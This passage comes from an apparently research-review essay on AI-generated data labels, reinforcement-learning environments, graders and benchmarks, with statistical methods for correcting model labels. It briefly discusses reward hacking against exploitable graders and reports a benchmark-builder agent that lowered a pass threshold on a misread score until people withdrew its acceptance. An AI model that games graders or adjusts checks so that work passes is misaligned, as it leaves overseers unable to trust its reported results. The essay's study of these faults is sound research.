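By 2023, models were outperforming crowd workers, the cheapest human labellers. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared the two on 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than $0.003 per label, or $3,000 per million, about a thirtieth of what crowd workers cost.

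Trained coders are a harder standard. Nakamura and colleagues took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers label them from the same codebooks. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The crowd workers agreed with the students much less often. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among the students and between students and models.

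GPT-5.5 helped draft the codebooks and was also one of the 13 models, so the instructions may have suited language models unusually well. However, the main findings held in three studies for which Nakamura and colleagues had the original codebooks.

*Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar result for a task with many categories. Two people sorted software-engineering papers into 22 research problems and agreed on 65.9% of them. A model's agreement with the two coders ranged from 67.0% to 81.8%.

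Low agreement with people doesn't always mean a model's labels are worse. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five models label teachers' messages to an AI system with any of 72 codes. They measured overlap as the number of codes both labellers assigned, divided by the number either assigned. Overlap averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model.

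An education researcher then compared pairs of labels without knowing who had made them, and preferred the human labels 51.5% of the time and the model labels 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. For several codes, the researcher rejected a reading that the human coders shared and preferred the models' reading. The coders had discussed borderline cases together in three rounds of practice, which may have given them common habits as well as standards. But the study relied on only one researcher for this comparison, whose own habits could have affected the result.

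When careful people read the same text differently, hiring more of them won't reveal a correct answer, so somebody has to decide what the label should mean. Automated AI researchers could find the ambiguous cases and draft clearer rules in minutes, but the choice between two reasonable definitions depends on what the dataset is for.

### Subjective, specialist and rare labels

Models still do badly at some tasks that people find fairly easy. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) tested models on Bengali social media posts, and on average they missed about 37 of 46 hateful posts and 26 of 35 sarcastic ones. They tended to default to "no" or "neutral" when the meaning depended on context. The counts are small, but the gap is too large for a few unusual posts to explain.

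On other subjective tasks, people are unreliable too. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) concludes that neither human nor model labels for evaluative language agreed well enough to train a classifier. The human annotators were all non-native speakers of English, and the guidelines did not make clear whether to count implied judgements, so clearer guidelines might have improved both sets of labels.

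In specialist work, the obstacle is missing expertise. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tested models on five datasets from three professional fields. The models fell short of human experts, and in most settings reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did not do significantly better than other models. Models have since become much stronger, so the size of that gap is out of date, but the false diagnoses in the 2026 medical study suggest that models can still confuse specialist categories.

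When a class is rare, a large share of a model's positive labels can be wrong even if the model is very accurate. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break a platform's rules, and a model catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless posts. That adds 999 false positives, so about half of the posts it flags are harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses this arithmetic to argue that false positives matter more than missed cases when the class is rare.

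Such labels can make a good system look poor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, and a labelling model finds all 100 but also marks 5% of the clear scans, adding 45 false tumours. A diagnostic system that detects 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 10% of clear scans would flag 90 of the real tumours and about 4.5 of the false ones. Tested against these labels, it would seem to detect only 65% of the 145 labelled tumours. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found the same kind of underestimate in simulations of radiology data.

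Overall agreement can hide these failures. If 89% of the ratings in a dataset are "5", a model that always answers "5" agrees with people 89% of the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for replacing human annotators, but such a model would pass the test unless a correction gave each class equal weight.

### How accurate labels lead to wrong conclusions

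Researchers often use labels to compare groups, where small labeling errors can matter a great deal. Suppose two political parties each publish 5,000 sentences, and 30% of each party's sentences express right-wing economic views. A model labels the first party's sentences correctly but marks 33% of the second party's as right-wing, perhaps because it associates that party's vocabulary with the right. The gap is more than three standard errors, so it would be statistically significant in a routine test. The same gap would be well within chance with 100 sentences per party, so adding more model labels makes the false conclusion look more certain.

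In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, first with human labels and then with model labels. Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and labels from small models about half the time. Each figure averages the error rate for hypotheses with no effect in the human labels and the error rate for those with an effect. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Error rates were highest, near 70%, for results close to the threshold of statistical significance.

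A dishonest researcher could also often find a model and prompt that produce a false positive. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one of the tested combinations produced a statistically significant result.

Ambiguous texts can't explain all of these errors. Where several annotators had labelled a text, Baumann and colleagues removed it if the annotators disagreed. They also found no link between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This makes the political science comparison less reassuring, since a model can match people on most texts and still make errors that favour one group. However, they tested models from 2025 and earlier, such as Qwen 3 and GPT-4o, and current models probably make fewer such errors.

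The direction of the bias can also differ between models. According to *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), some models label too leniently, which can make an online platform look safer than it is, while others choose neutral labels too often and make public opinion look more moderate than it is. A researcher who switches models halfway through a project could reverse the result without noticing. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalyzed a trial of school lessons using labels from eight models in place of the human scores. The estimated benefit changed with the model, and a model's correlation with the human scores did not reliably predict how far off its estimate was.

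### Correcting model labels with a few trusted ones

A researcher who knows the model's average error can subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for this that extends an older technique from survey sampling.

In the earlier example of a million software conversations, a model labels 58% as solved. In a random sample of 400, experts label 51% as solved and the model labels 57%. The model's figure is six points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole dataset is 52%.

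In general, let *f* be the model's label and *y* the trusted label, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. If *N* items have only model labels and *n* have both, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*f*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ),

where *i* runs over the large set and *j* over the trusted sample. Its variance is

Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*f* − *y*)/*n*.

Model labels cost little, so *N* can be large enough to make the first term negligible. Classical sampling, which uses only the trusted labels, has variance Var(*y*)/*n*. The correction therefore saves expert work when the model's errors vary less than the trusted labels do.

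Suppose that half of the true labels are yes and the model is equally likely to err in either direction. Then Var(*y*) is 0.25. If the model agrees with the experts a share *a* of the time, *f* − *y* is zero in those cases and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1, so its variance is 1 − *a*. The number of trusted labels needed falls by a factor of

0.25/(1 − *a*).

At 90% agreement the factor is 2.5, and at 80% it is 1.25. At 75% the model saves nothing, and below that the correction is worse than ignoring the model.

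A tuned version does somewhat better. *PPI++* (2023) mixes the corrected estimate with the classical one and chooses the weights from the data, so a poor model counts for less. With unlimited model labels, the best possible saving is

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between model labels and trusted labels. In the evenly split example, ρ is 2*a* − 1. The table gives the approximate number of trusted labels needed to estimate a percentage to within three points with 95% confidence. Classical sampling needs 1,067.

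| Model's agreement with experts | Trusted labels, original method | Trusted labels, tuned method |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,281 | 896 |
| 80% | 854 | 683 |
| 90% | 427 | 384 |
| 95% | 213 | 203 |

These numbers do not depend on the size of the dataset, so a billion conversations would need no more expert labels than a million. The method therefore suits very large datasets, but it corrects the average and does not show which individual labels are wrong.

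Statistical correction also can't create information that the trusted sample lacks. When Baumann and colleagues applied related corrections to their hypotheses, false positives fell to the intended rate, but the rate of missed effects rose by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added model labels without correcting them.

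Using the same correction for a new model can be risky. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the judge's scores rise only from 60% to 84%. Lee and colleagues recover the true score with

(*p* + *s*₀ − 1)/(*s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1),

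where *p* is the raw score, *s*₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and *s*₁ is the share of right answers it accepts. This still works if the new model is right more often than the one in the trusted sample, as long as *s*₀ and *s*₁ stay the same. A new model may make mistakes that the judge finds harder to spot, however, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one set of trusted labels will do for several models. During a takeoff, developers might need fresh expert labels for every generation.

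### The factor-of-two limit

The newest models are harder to judge because they may be better than the judge. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and five more, for a true score of 85, while Model B gets them right and fifteen more, for a true score of 95. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers as mistakes and accepts the wrong ones. It therefore gives A 95 and B 85, ranking the weaker model higher.

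Trusted labels can correct scores based on a model judge's labels, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on this method in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best correction at most halves the number of trusted labels needed, however many labels the judge provides.

For example, suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge catches all ten mistakes but also rejects ten correct answers. The judge's verdicts are right 99% of the time, but half of its rejections are false, and the developer wants to measure the model's error rate. The saving is 1.98-fold. In the evenly split example, a judge with 90% accuracy gave a 2.8-fold saving. That falls to 1.6-fold if the model is also right 90% of the time and the judge errs equally often on right and wrong answers.

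The proof assumes that the developer picks the trusted items at random and wants an estimate that is right on average. It also assumes that each answer and each verdict is either right or wrong, although Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that gives probabilities faces the same limit with the prediction-powered method. Finally, it assumes that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers.

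The last assumption fails when the judge is stronger than the model it judges. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of twenty. Companies can use stronger judges to test small, cheap models, but nobody has a stronger model to judge the strongest one. Giving the judge more time or a reference solution could help on tasks where checking is much easier than solving.

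The same assumption hardly applies to a proof checker, which can verify a formal proof that it could never have found. Experts then only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. The assumption also doesn't apply to a test suite if passing the tests is all that matters. But tests may not save many trusted labels if the developer wants to know whether programmers would accept the code. Suppose 60% of a model's repairs pass the tests, and programmers would accept half of those and none of the others. The test results match the programmers' judgments 70% of the time, while the model succeeds only 30% of the time, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply. Even so, the tests reduce the number of trusted labels needed only 1.4-fold.

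In experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the limit allows. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. When judges gave yes/no verdicts, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Sampling the trusted items separately from different groups of questions made little difference to the limit. For the strongest models, adding a judge to this sampling rarely saved more than half of the trusted labels.

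### Labels for training and labels for measurement

A model can learn well from labels that would be too inaccurate to test it. Suppose 10% of evenly split yes/no labels are wrong at random. The errors shrink the visible difference between the two classes to 80% of its true size. In simple statistical models, a developer can compensate with about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many labels, which is inexpensive if each one costs a fraction of a cent. In a test, the same errors would lower a model's score from 95% to 86%, and adding more questions with equally bad labels would not correct the score.

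Systematic labeling errors are more harmful in training. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers on TikTok comments labeled by either people or models. The classifiers trained on model labels scored higher overall, but they also learned the models' tendency to flag comments about border control. Such comments made up four to five times as large a share of their false positives as of the test set, compared with 2.4 times for the classifier trained on human labels. The test set contained only about 11 of these comments, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

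Missing labels for rare classes can do more damage than wrong labels. In *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025), a classifier of customer requests lost accuracy faster when correct labels were missing than when wrong ones were added, probably because some types of request already had few examples.

A developer who needs most individual labels to be right can send the doubtful ones to experts. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) gives a method that has a high probability of capping the share of wrong labels. Experts label a small sample to find the level of model uncertainty above which errors become too common, then label every item above that level. Unlike the correction for an average, the experts' work grows with the dataset. If the model is too uncertain about 5% of a million items, experts must label 50,000.

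Filtering can further improve training data, so AI could do nearly all the labelling for training in fields where its errors are mostly random. Measuring the strongest models would take much more human time. Suppose a model succeeds on about 90% of tasks, and a developer wants to know the true rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Classical sampling needs about 3,460 expert verdicts. If each verdict takes ten minutes, twenty experts could finish in less than a working week. If each takes a full day, because the tasks are long and the mistakes subtle, the same experts need about 35 weeks. Adding an AI judge no better than the model being tested could at best halve that, to about 17 weeks.

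## Training tasks and environments generated by AI

Reinforcement learning uses an automatic grader to score the model's attempts, so it doesn't need a trusted label for every answer. The same grader can score thousands of attempts, so a fault in it will reward the wrong behaviour repeatedly. Several research groups now have AI write entire training environments, including the graders, often for less than a dollar each. Checking that an environment works and that a model learns something useful from it takes much more work.

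### One task from start to finish

In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) built environments for agents that operate phone apps. They worked with mini-apps inside WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. One task is to order a beef burger without onions. Training on the real apps is slow, and a grader can't access the apps' internal records.

The pipeline starts with an agent trying to order a burger in a real food-ordering app while the system saves every screenshot and action. A failed attempt is enough, since it still shows what the pages look like and how they connect. From this record, a code-writing model plans a small web application and writes it file by file. The application needs a menu, a cart, a database that stores the cart's contents, and some wrong items so that the agent has to choose. The model leaves out everything the task doesn't require.

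The same model writes the grader, a function that reads the application's stored data. For the burger, the score is

*r* = α × [the cart has a burger] + (1 − α) × [the cart has no onions],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and α sets the weight of the first condition. If α is 0.5, a burger with onions earns half marks.

The model then rereads its code, looking mainly for mistakes in the grader. It also writes a reference solution, a script that clicks through the ideal order from start to finish. If the script can't complete the order, or completes it without earning the reward, the pipeline tries again, up to five times in all.

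A grader can pass this check and still be wrong. An empty cart has no onions, so under the formula an agent that does nothing earns half marks, the same as one that orders the burger with onions. The script misses this error because it tries only the correct order. The error is easy to fix by giving credit for the missing onions only if the cart contains a burger, but someone first has to think of testing an empty cart.

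Cao and colleagues spent $302.12 generating environments for 1,118 tasks, or about 27 cents each. Only 27% of the environments passed their own check on the first attempt, but 82.65% passed within five. The team kept the last version of each one that still failed, so about one environment in six had never passed.

### Cheap and expensive pipelines

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with only the names of 100 popular websites. Their system, Agent World Model, expanded these into 1,000 scenarios, such as online shops and travel services. For each scenario, GPT-5 wrote ten tasks and then a database that could support them. A task about cancelling an order, for example, needs a table of orders with at least one order to cancel. GPT-5 also wrote the tools through which an agent reads and changes the database, and code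 that compares the database before and after each attempt. The average environment had 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code. Generation cost about $57 per 100 samples, or about 57 cents per environment if each sample is one environment.

Other pipelines start from something that already works. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a system in which agents deliberately break a working computer set-up, and the training task is to repair it. Because the set-up worked before, a repair is known to exist.

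Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, rewrote 100 existing tasks for agents that use a command line. Each new environment took fewer than 30,000 tokens. *RSI-Forge* (2026), which builds environments from research papers in harder fields such as robotics and chemistry, used a median of 170 million tokens for each environment it accepted, around 6,000 times as many. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that comes to $170, close to the bottom of the $200 to $2,000 range for commercial tasks. AI labour is extremely cheap for a simple environment such as a toy burger shop, but the saving on a demanding research task may be much smaller.

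### Finding out that an environment is wrong

*LegoEnv* (2026) calls generating an environment "the easy half" of the work and finding its errors the hard half. The best evidence for this is in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, for which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 websites in areas such as banking and healthcare, with 6,842 tasks. The average site had 12.4 defects, such as dead links, prices that differed between pages and missing buttons. Only 48.6% of the tasks were solvable.

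Their system searches for a sequence of actions that completes each task, repairs whatever blocks it and rechecks the affected pages. This reduced the average number of defects to 3.3 and raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%. It took 18 minutes per site.

The feasibility figure is partly circular, because the system keeps repairing a site until its search finds a solution to every task. Results from human testers are more independent. People completed 36.9% of the tasks on the original sites and 91.4% on the repaired ones. With only fixed rules for links and database fields, the share of feasible tasks rose slightly to 53.2%, but human success fell to 27.2%.

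Placeholder text and odd values were the most common defects, but they did little damage to training. A missing submit button was much more harmful, because an agent that does everything else right still fails. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feasibility check from their system, the trained agent's success rate fell from 58.7% to 38.5%.

Code that runs can still have bugs. Two models reviewed 100 of the Agent World Model environments, and one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Wang, Xu and colleagues traced 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle. More seriously, 11.5% to 14% of tasks were impossible. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5 as the generator, the share of environments whose code ran successfully rose from 87% to 99%, but the share with at least one bug also rose, from 83% to 89%.

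Several rounds of testing help catch faults in generated environments. One round of repairs raised the share of usable environments in *LegoEnv* from 71.6% to 88.3%. In *RSI-Forge*, 79% of the environments that eventually passed had needed repair. Some faults appeared only late. 21% of the environments needed repairs when a separate agent tried to reproduce the result, and 20% needed them during end-to-end testing.

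Faulty tasks waste computing power as well. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computation per task. If only 48.6% of a laboratory's training tasks were feasible, it would spend about $4,900 for each feasible one. If 94.8% were feasible, it would spend about $2,500. The laboratory could drop tasks that no attempt solves, but it might then lose the hard tasks it most wants. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if customers think cheap tasks cost them more in the end. Even if the true computation cost is a tenth of Mechanize's estimate, checking a task is worth far more than the 27 cents it cost to generate.

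### Graders that reward the wrong thing

A grader must also withstand reward hacking. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *CUA-GYM* by giving two agents separate jobs. One agent builds the starting state and a correctly finished state. The other writes the grader from the task description and can inspect both states, but can't see the scripts that produced them. If one agent did both jobs, its grader would tend to check whether the model had followed the builder's steps rather than whether the task was complete. Running the grader on the starting state would also reveal whether it gives half marks for an empty cart.

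In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) test each grader on deliberately wrong results, such as a booking with a missing step or an incorrect value. They also have an agent attempt each task five times and keep the task only if at least two attempts succeed. This filter removes impossible tasks but also most of the hardest solvable ones. A task the agent solves 10% of the time has only an 8% chance of being kept.

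Code graders have a large advantage over judges that rely only on the screen. When Cao and colleagues ran their trained agent in 149 generated environments, a model judging from screenshots counted 71.8% as successes, while the code graders counted only 49.0% as full successes. If the code graders were right, nearly a third of the judge's approvals were wrong. In one case, the judge missed that the agent had booked a ride with the wrong stops.

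Wang, Xu and colleagues nevertheless got better results when GPT-5 made the final decision, based partly on the code's results. Their generated environments sometimes malfunctioned, and code alone would then mark a good attempt as a failure. A model judge can take such malfunctions into account, but it is less consistent. When GPT-5.1 judged the same 100 attempts five times each, its verdicts changed on about 9% of them.

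None of these methods can rule out an exploit that nobody thought to test for. A more capable model will probably find more exploits, so developers would need to retest old graders with each new generation of models.

### Difficulty and variety

Training needs tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If each of *G* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least one of each is

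1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

With eight attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, 34% for one it solves 95% of the time, and 15% for one it solves 2% of the time. Increasing the number of attempts to 64 raises the last figure to 73% but takes eight times as much compute.

Wu and colleagues try to generate tasks that the model will solve about half the time. They measure its success on an existing task, then choose whether to make the new version harder, easier or merely different. If the model solves a task 90% of the time, the system adds constraints, and the researchers expect the success rate to fall to about 65%. They use a fixed guess for the size of this drop rather than measuring it.

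Meta's Autodata system, which produces questions with grading criteria rather than working software, measures difficulty directly. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a version tested on computer science papers. One model reads a paper and writes a question, a reference answer and the grading criteria. Two models, with 4 billion and 397 billion parameters, then answer the question. The system keeps it if the large model scores at least 65%, the small one scores below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 points. Otherwise, the system returns feedback on what went wrong and requests a new question.

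Each accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average. In 80% of the failed rounds, the question was too easy for the small model. With legal documents, the first questions were so hard that the small model often scored zero, and the system had to make them easier.

This method may be less useful to a company training its strongest model, because the company has no larger model to compare it with. Kulikov and colleagues suggest that one model could fill both roles, with extra thinking time or information in the stronger role, but all their experiments used the much larger model for that role.

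A set of well-calibrated tasks can still be too narrow. In Agent World Model, training on ten environments made a small model much worse, while training on 100 helped and 526 helped more. Wang, Lu and colleagues also found that increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80 improved performance more than extra attempts in the same environments could. They chose which applications to imitate using surveys of occupations and software use, which should make the collection more representative of office work. But the tasks came largely from documentation and web research, with no record of what experienced employees find difficult.

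### What models gained from the training

These projects tested their trained models on tasks from outside the generated training sets. Most reported gains, though of very different sizes.

| Project | Model trained | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 32 billion parameters | 149 tasks in real phone apps | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | 8 billion | MCP-Universe, tasks using real online services | 6.7% | 11.2% |
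| Wu and colleagues | 35 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | 397 billion | OSWorld-Verified, desktop computer tasks | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | 397 billion | WebArena, website tasks | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Kulikov and colleagues | 4 billion | PRBench-Legal, legal questions | 28.0% | 44.1% |

Cao and colleagues emphasise that their agent beat one trained on the real apps, which scored 40.9%, but the difference was two tasks out of 149, which is well within chance. The more useful finding is that training on the generated apps worked about as well and cost far less. Renting phones and judging attempts on the real apps would have cost more than $28,000 for one pass through 1,000 tasks.

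The Autodata result is notable because no program can settle most legal questions. But ordinary prompting, without the repeated rounds, had already raised the score to 37.7%, so the more elaborate method added less than half of the gain. On a mathematics and physics test, the full method raised the score only from 50.4% to 51.5%.

Zhang and colleagues compared unrepaired and repaired generated websites for training a very small agent. The agent completed 12.4% of a set of WebArena tasks after training on the unrepaired sites, and 18.6% after training on the repaired sites with rewards for partial progress. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the figures were 29.6% and 43.8%.

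Some gains may not carry over to other tests. When Yu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model from Agent World Model on four benchmarks, it matched the original, untrained model on three and did slightly worse on the fourth. Their set-up may have been unfavourable, because they were promoting a rival method and every small model scored much lower on their version of one shared benchmark. In *LegoEnv*, reinforcement learning raised a strong model's score from 37.6% to 40.3%, but only one of 18 comparisons between trained and untrained models was statistically significant.

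Many of the trained models were also weaker than the AI that built their environments. Wang, Lu and colleagues had their models imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 before training them with reinforcement learning. Claude scored 72.9% on OSWorld-Verified, almost the same as the best trained model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating Claude, which wouldn't help a developer whose own model is already the strongest.

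### The market for human-made environments

Laboratories still spend heavily on environments that people design. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

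These prices do not prove that AI can't do the work, because they also cover management, quality control, profit and, for exclusive deals, keeping the environment from competitors. Price also matters less to a laboratory than it might seem, because computing power costs much more. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion.

Poor quality better explains why buyers haven't switched to the cheapest product. A researcher at one laboratory told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that builders let AI write the site with little checking. This produced many useless environments. The researcher had no obvious reason to exaggerate, unlike the companies that sell alternatives. The repaired websites in Zhang and colleagues' study suggest that AI can fix many of the bugs, but a site without bugs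 may still be nothing like the software people use.

Builders disagree about whether experts are scarce. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs reported a shortage, while one founder told Barber and Denain that experts were easier to find than to manage. Both sell environments, and customers have more reason to pay an outside company if recruiting or managing experts is difficult. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write training tasks, notes that every new field needs its own experts. It proposes automating task writing so that the supply of tasks depends on computing power rather than on experts.

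Automation would remove much of the engineering work. Wang, Lu and colleagues estimate that an expert needs hours to make one computer-use task by hand. At five hours each, their 32,112 tasks would have taken about 80 person-years. But an expert knows which mistakes matter and what a good result looks like, and a model may not have learned this from published text. In fields such as law, a few experts could review the grading criteria while AI writes and tests thousands of tasks. Scarce experts could then contribute to many more tasks, provided their standards are consistent enough to apply to many cases.

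Some human work already includes AI labour. A researcher complained to Barber and Denain that it was hard to make sure contractors weren't just using language models to write their tasks.

### Whether better environments speed up AI research

Davidson expects AI systems to build environments that target their own weaknesses as researchers. Current evidence supports parts of this. Wu and colleagues used 100 generated tasks to improve a model's software repair, and programming is a large part of AI research. *RSI-Forge* shows that agents can build environments from scientific papers, although only 6 of its 180 environments were in machine learning.

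AI can also improve the process of making training data. Kulikov and colleagues had an agent study the failures of their question-writing system and rewrite its instructions. Among other changes, the agent added a rule to reject any question that a model could answer without reading the paper. Over 233 rounds, the share of questions that met the difficulty criteria rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. This is a small example of AI doing data research, but the percentage measures how well the questions separated a small model from a large one, not how much a model learned from them.

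A self-reinforcing process would also require the trained model to become better at building environments. Kulikov and colleagues changed the agent's instructions but did not train the model behind it. Cao and colleagues found that a model could sometimes build a working app but couldn't complete the task inside it. They suggest that a model could therefore learn from its own environments, but leave the experiment to future work.

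Measuring how much generated tasks help is slow, even when generating them is fast. *AutoDataBench* points out that a training run uses a whole batch of tasks and returns one score for the batch. To find out which kinds of task helped, researchers have to compare several training runs, as they do with rephrased text.

Environments for AI research also use more computing power than most, because an attempt may include running an experiment. Suppose a task asks a model to improve a training method, and testing each answer takes one hour on eight chips. If the model makes 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, grading alone takes 512,000 chip-hours, or about three weeks on 1,000 chips. AI labour might build all 1,000 environments in a day, but the model would still need three weeks to make one pass through them.

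## Benchmarks written and checked by AI

A benchmark has much the same parts as a training environment, but its faults are harder to notice. Researchers can test a batch of training tasks by training a model on them and seeing whether its benchmark scores rise, but they have no equally simple test for the benchmark itself. If the benchmark gives a worse model the higher score, they may adopt a bad training method and build on it for months.

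AI agents can write benchmark questions quickly. In *Embodied-BenchForge*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used them to build six benchmarks of 10,000 questions each about what a robot, car or drone sees. Each benchmark took 38 to 160 minutes. Four of the six used scenes from simulators, which already record where every object is. The questions still needed checking, since only 62.4% met the system's requirements without its verification and repair steps, compared with 93.7% with them. On a benchmark of real aerial photographs, inspecting only the finished questions left just 10.4% valid, because early mistakes had led to later ones.

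### What a benchmark has to do

A useful benchmark tests the skill its builders care about, gives correct verdicts and separates strong models from weak ones. If a company wanted to know which of two agents is better at repairing its billing software, wrong verdicts, like wrong labels, would distort the agents' scores no matter how many tasks the company used.

Separating the agents takes enough tasks. If they get different results on a share *d* of *n* tasks, and their scores differ by *g*, the standard error of that gap is

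√((*d* − *g*²)/*n*).

If *d* is 20% and the true gap is five percentage points, the standard error is about 4.4 points with 100 tasks, so chance could easily hide the gap. With 550 tasks, the standard error falls to about 1.9 points.

A benchmark can meet both criteria and still test the wrong skill. If every task is a one-line fix, correctly grading thousands of them gives little evidence about whether an agent could redesign a billing database.

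### Tasks from code that people have merged

Every change that programmers merge into a company's code is a small problem with a known solution. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) used such changes at Meta to build benchmarks for five groups of developers there.

For each task, the model under test gets the title and summary of a change, along with the code from before the change, and writes its own version. GPT-5.5 compares this with the version the programmers merged and scores it from 0 to 100. The model passes if the score reaches a threshold, which ended up between 60 and 80. The code is private, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

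A separate AI agent, the builder, writes a database query that selects suitable changes, then runs four models on about 120 of them. The researchers have already sorted the models into tiers by release order and public results. For four of the five benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7 was in the top tier, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the middle, and Opus 4.5 at the bottom. The builder can accept a benchmark only if every model beats those in lower tiers by at least five percentage points and all pass rates are between 10% and 85%.

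If a benchmark fails these checks, the builder finds the cause and revises the benchmark. It starts with the query, then addresses task wording, technical faults and individual defective tasks, and adjusts the pass threshold last. It may not change the grader or the expected order without outside evidence, because otherwise it could pass the checks by altering the measurement.

On one benchmark, Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%. The builder then switched to larger changes, covering three to six files and at least 50 lines, which meant replacing 81 of the 96 tasks it was using for repairs. After the switch, Opus 4.7 scored 67% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 59%.

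One round takes about 480 attempts and can finish within a few hours if enough run in parallel. The builder needed two rounds for one benchmark and five for another. People reviewed every acceptance and had to intervene in three of the five benchmarks.

One early mistake shows why they did. Opus 4.5 scored zero because its model name was invalid. The builder took this for a lack of ability, lowered the pass threshold from 80 to 60, and accepted a benchmark that barely separated the models. The researchers later withdrew the acceptance and told the builder to check that models were running properly before interpreting their scores.

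Three engineers then reviewed a random sample of 30 tasks. They rated 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. Of the grader's 58 verdicts, they considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed a model for leaving out details that the task description never mentioned. The builder's checks miss this kind of fault when it lowers every model's score equally. Only one engineer rated each task, and the engineers could see the grader's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

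### Testing the finished benchmarks

A benchmark that the builder repairs until four models rank in the expected order might reflect the quirks of those four models. Shahidi and colleagues therefore used the finished queries to draw new tasks, and made comparisons that hadn't been used in construction. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort. Both gaps were statistically significant, and nine of the ten comparisons within individual benchmarks went in the expected direction. GPT-5.5 was also the grader and might have favoured its own work, but that can't explain the gap between the two Opus settings.

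The researchers also broke the benchmarks on purpose, mostly by changing the grader on about 50 tasks from one of them.

| Version | Pass rates of the four models | Pairs from different tiers in the expected order by average score |
|---|---|---|
| Real grader | 64–73% | 5 of 5 |
| Only trivial tasks, with at most five changed lines | 91–95% | 4 of 5 |
| Grader compares the answer with the solution to another task | 0% | 0 of 5 |
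| Grader reads only the model's account of its work | 90–96% | 5 of 5 |
| Grader has no reference solution | 90–100% | 5 of 5 |
| Score depends only on length | 54–65% | 3 of 5 |
| Pass threshold of 10 out of 100 | 98–100% | 5 of 5 |

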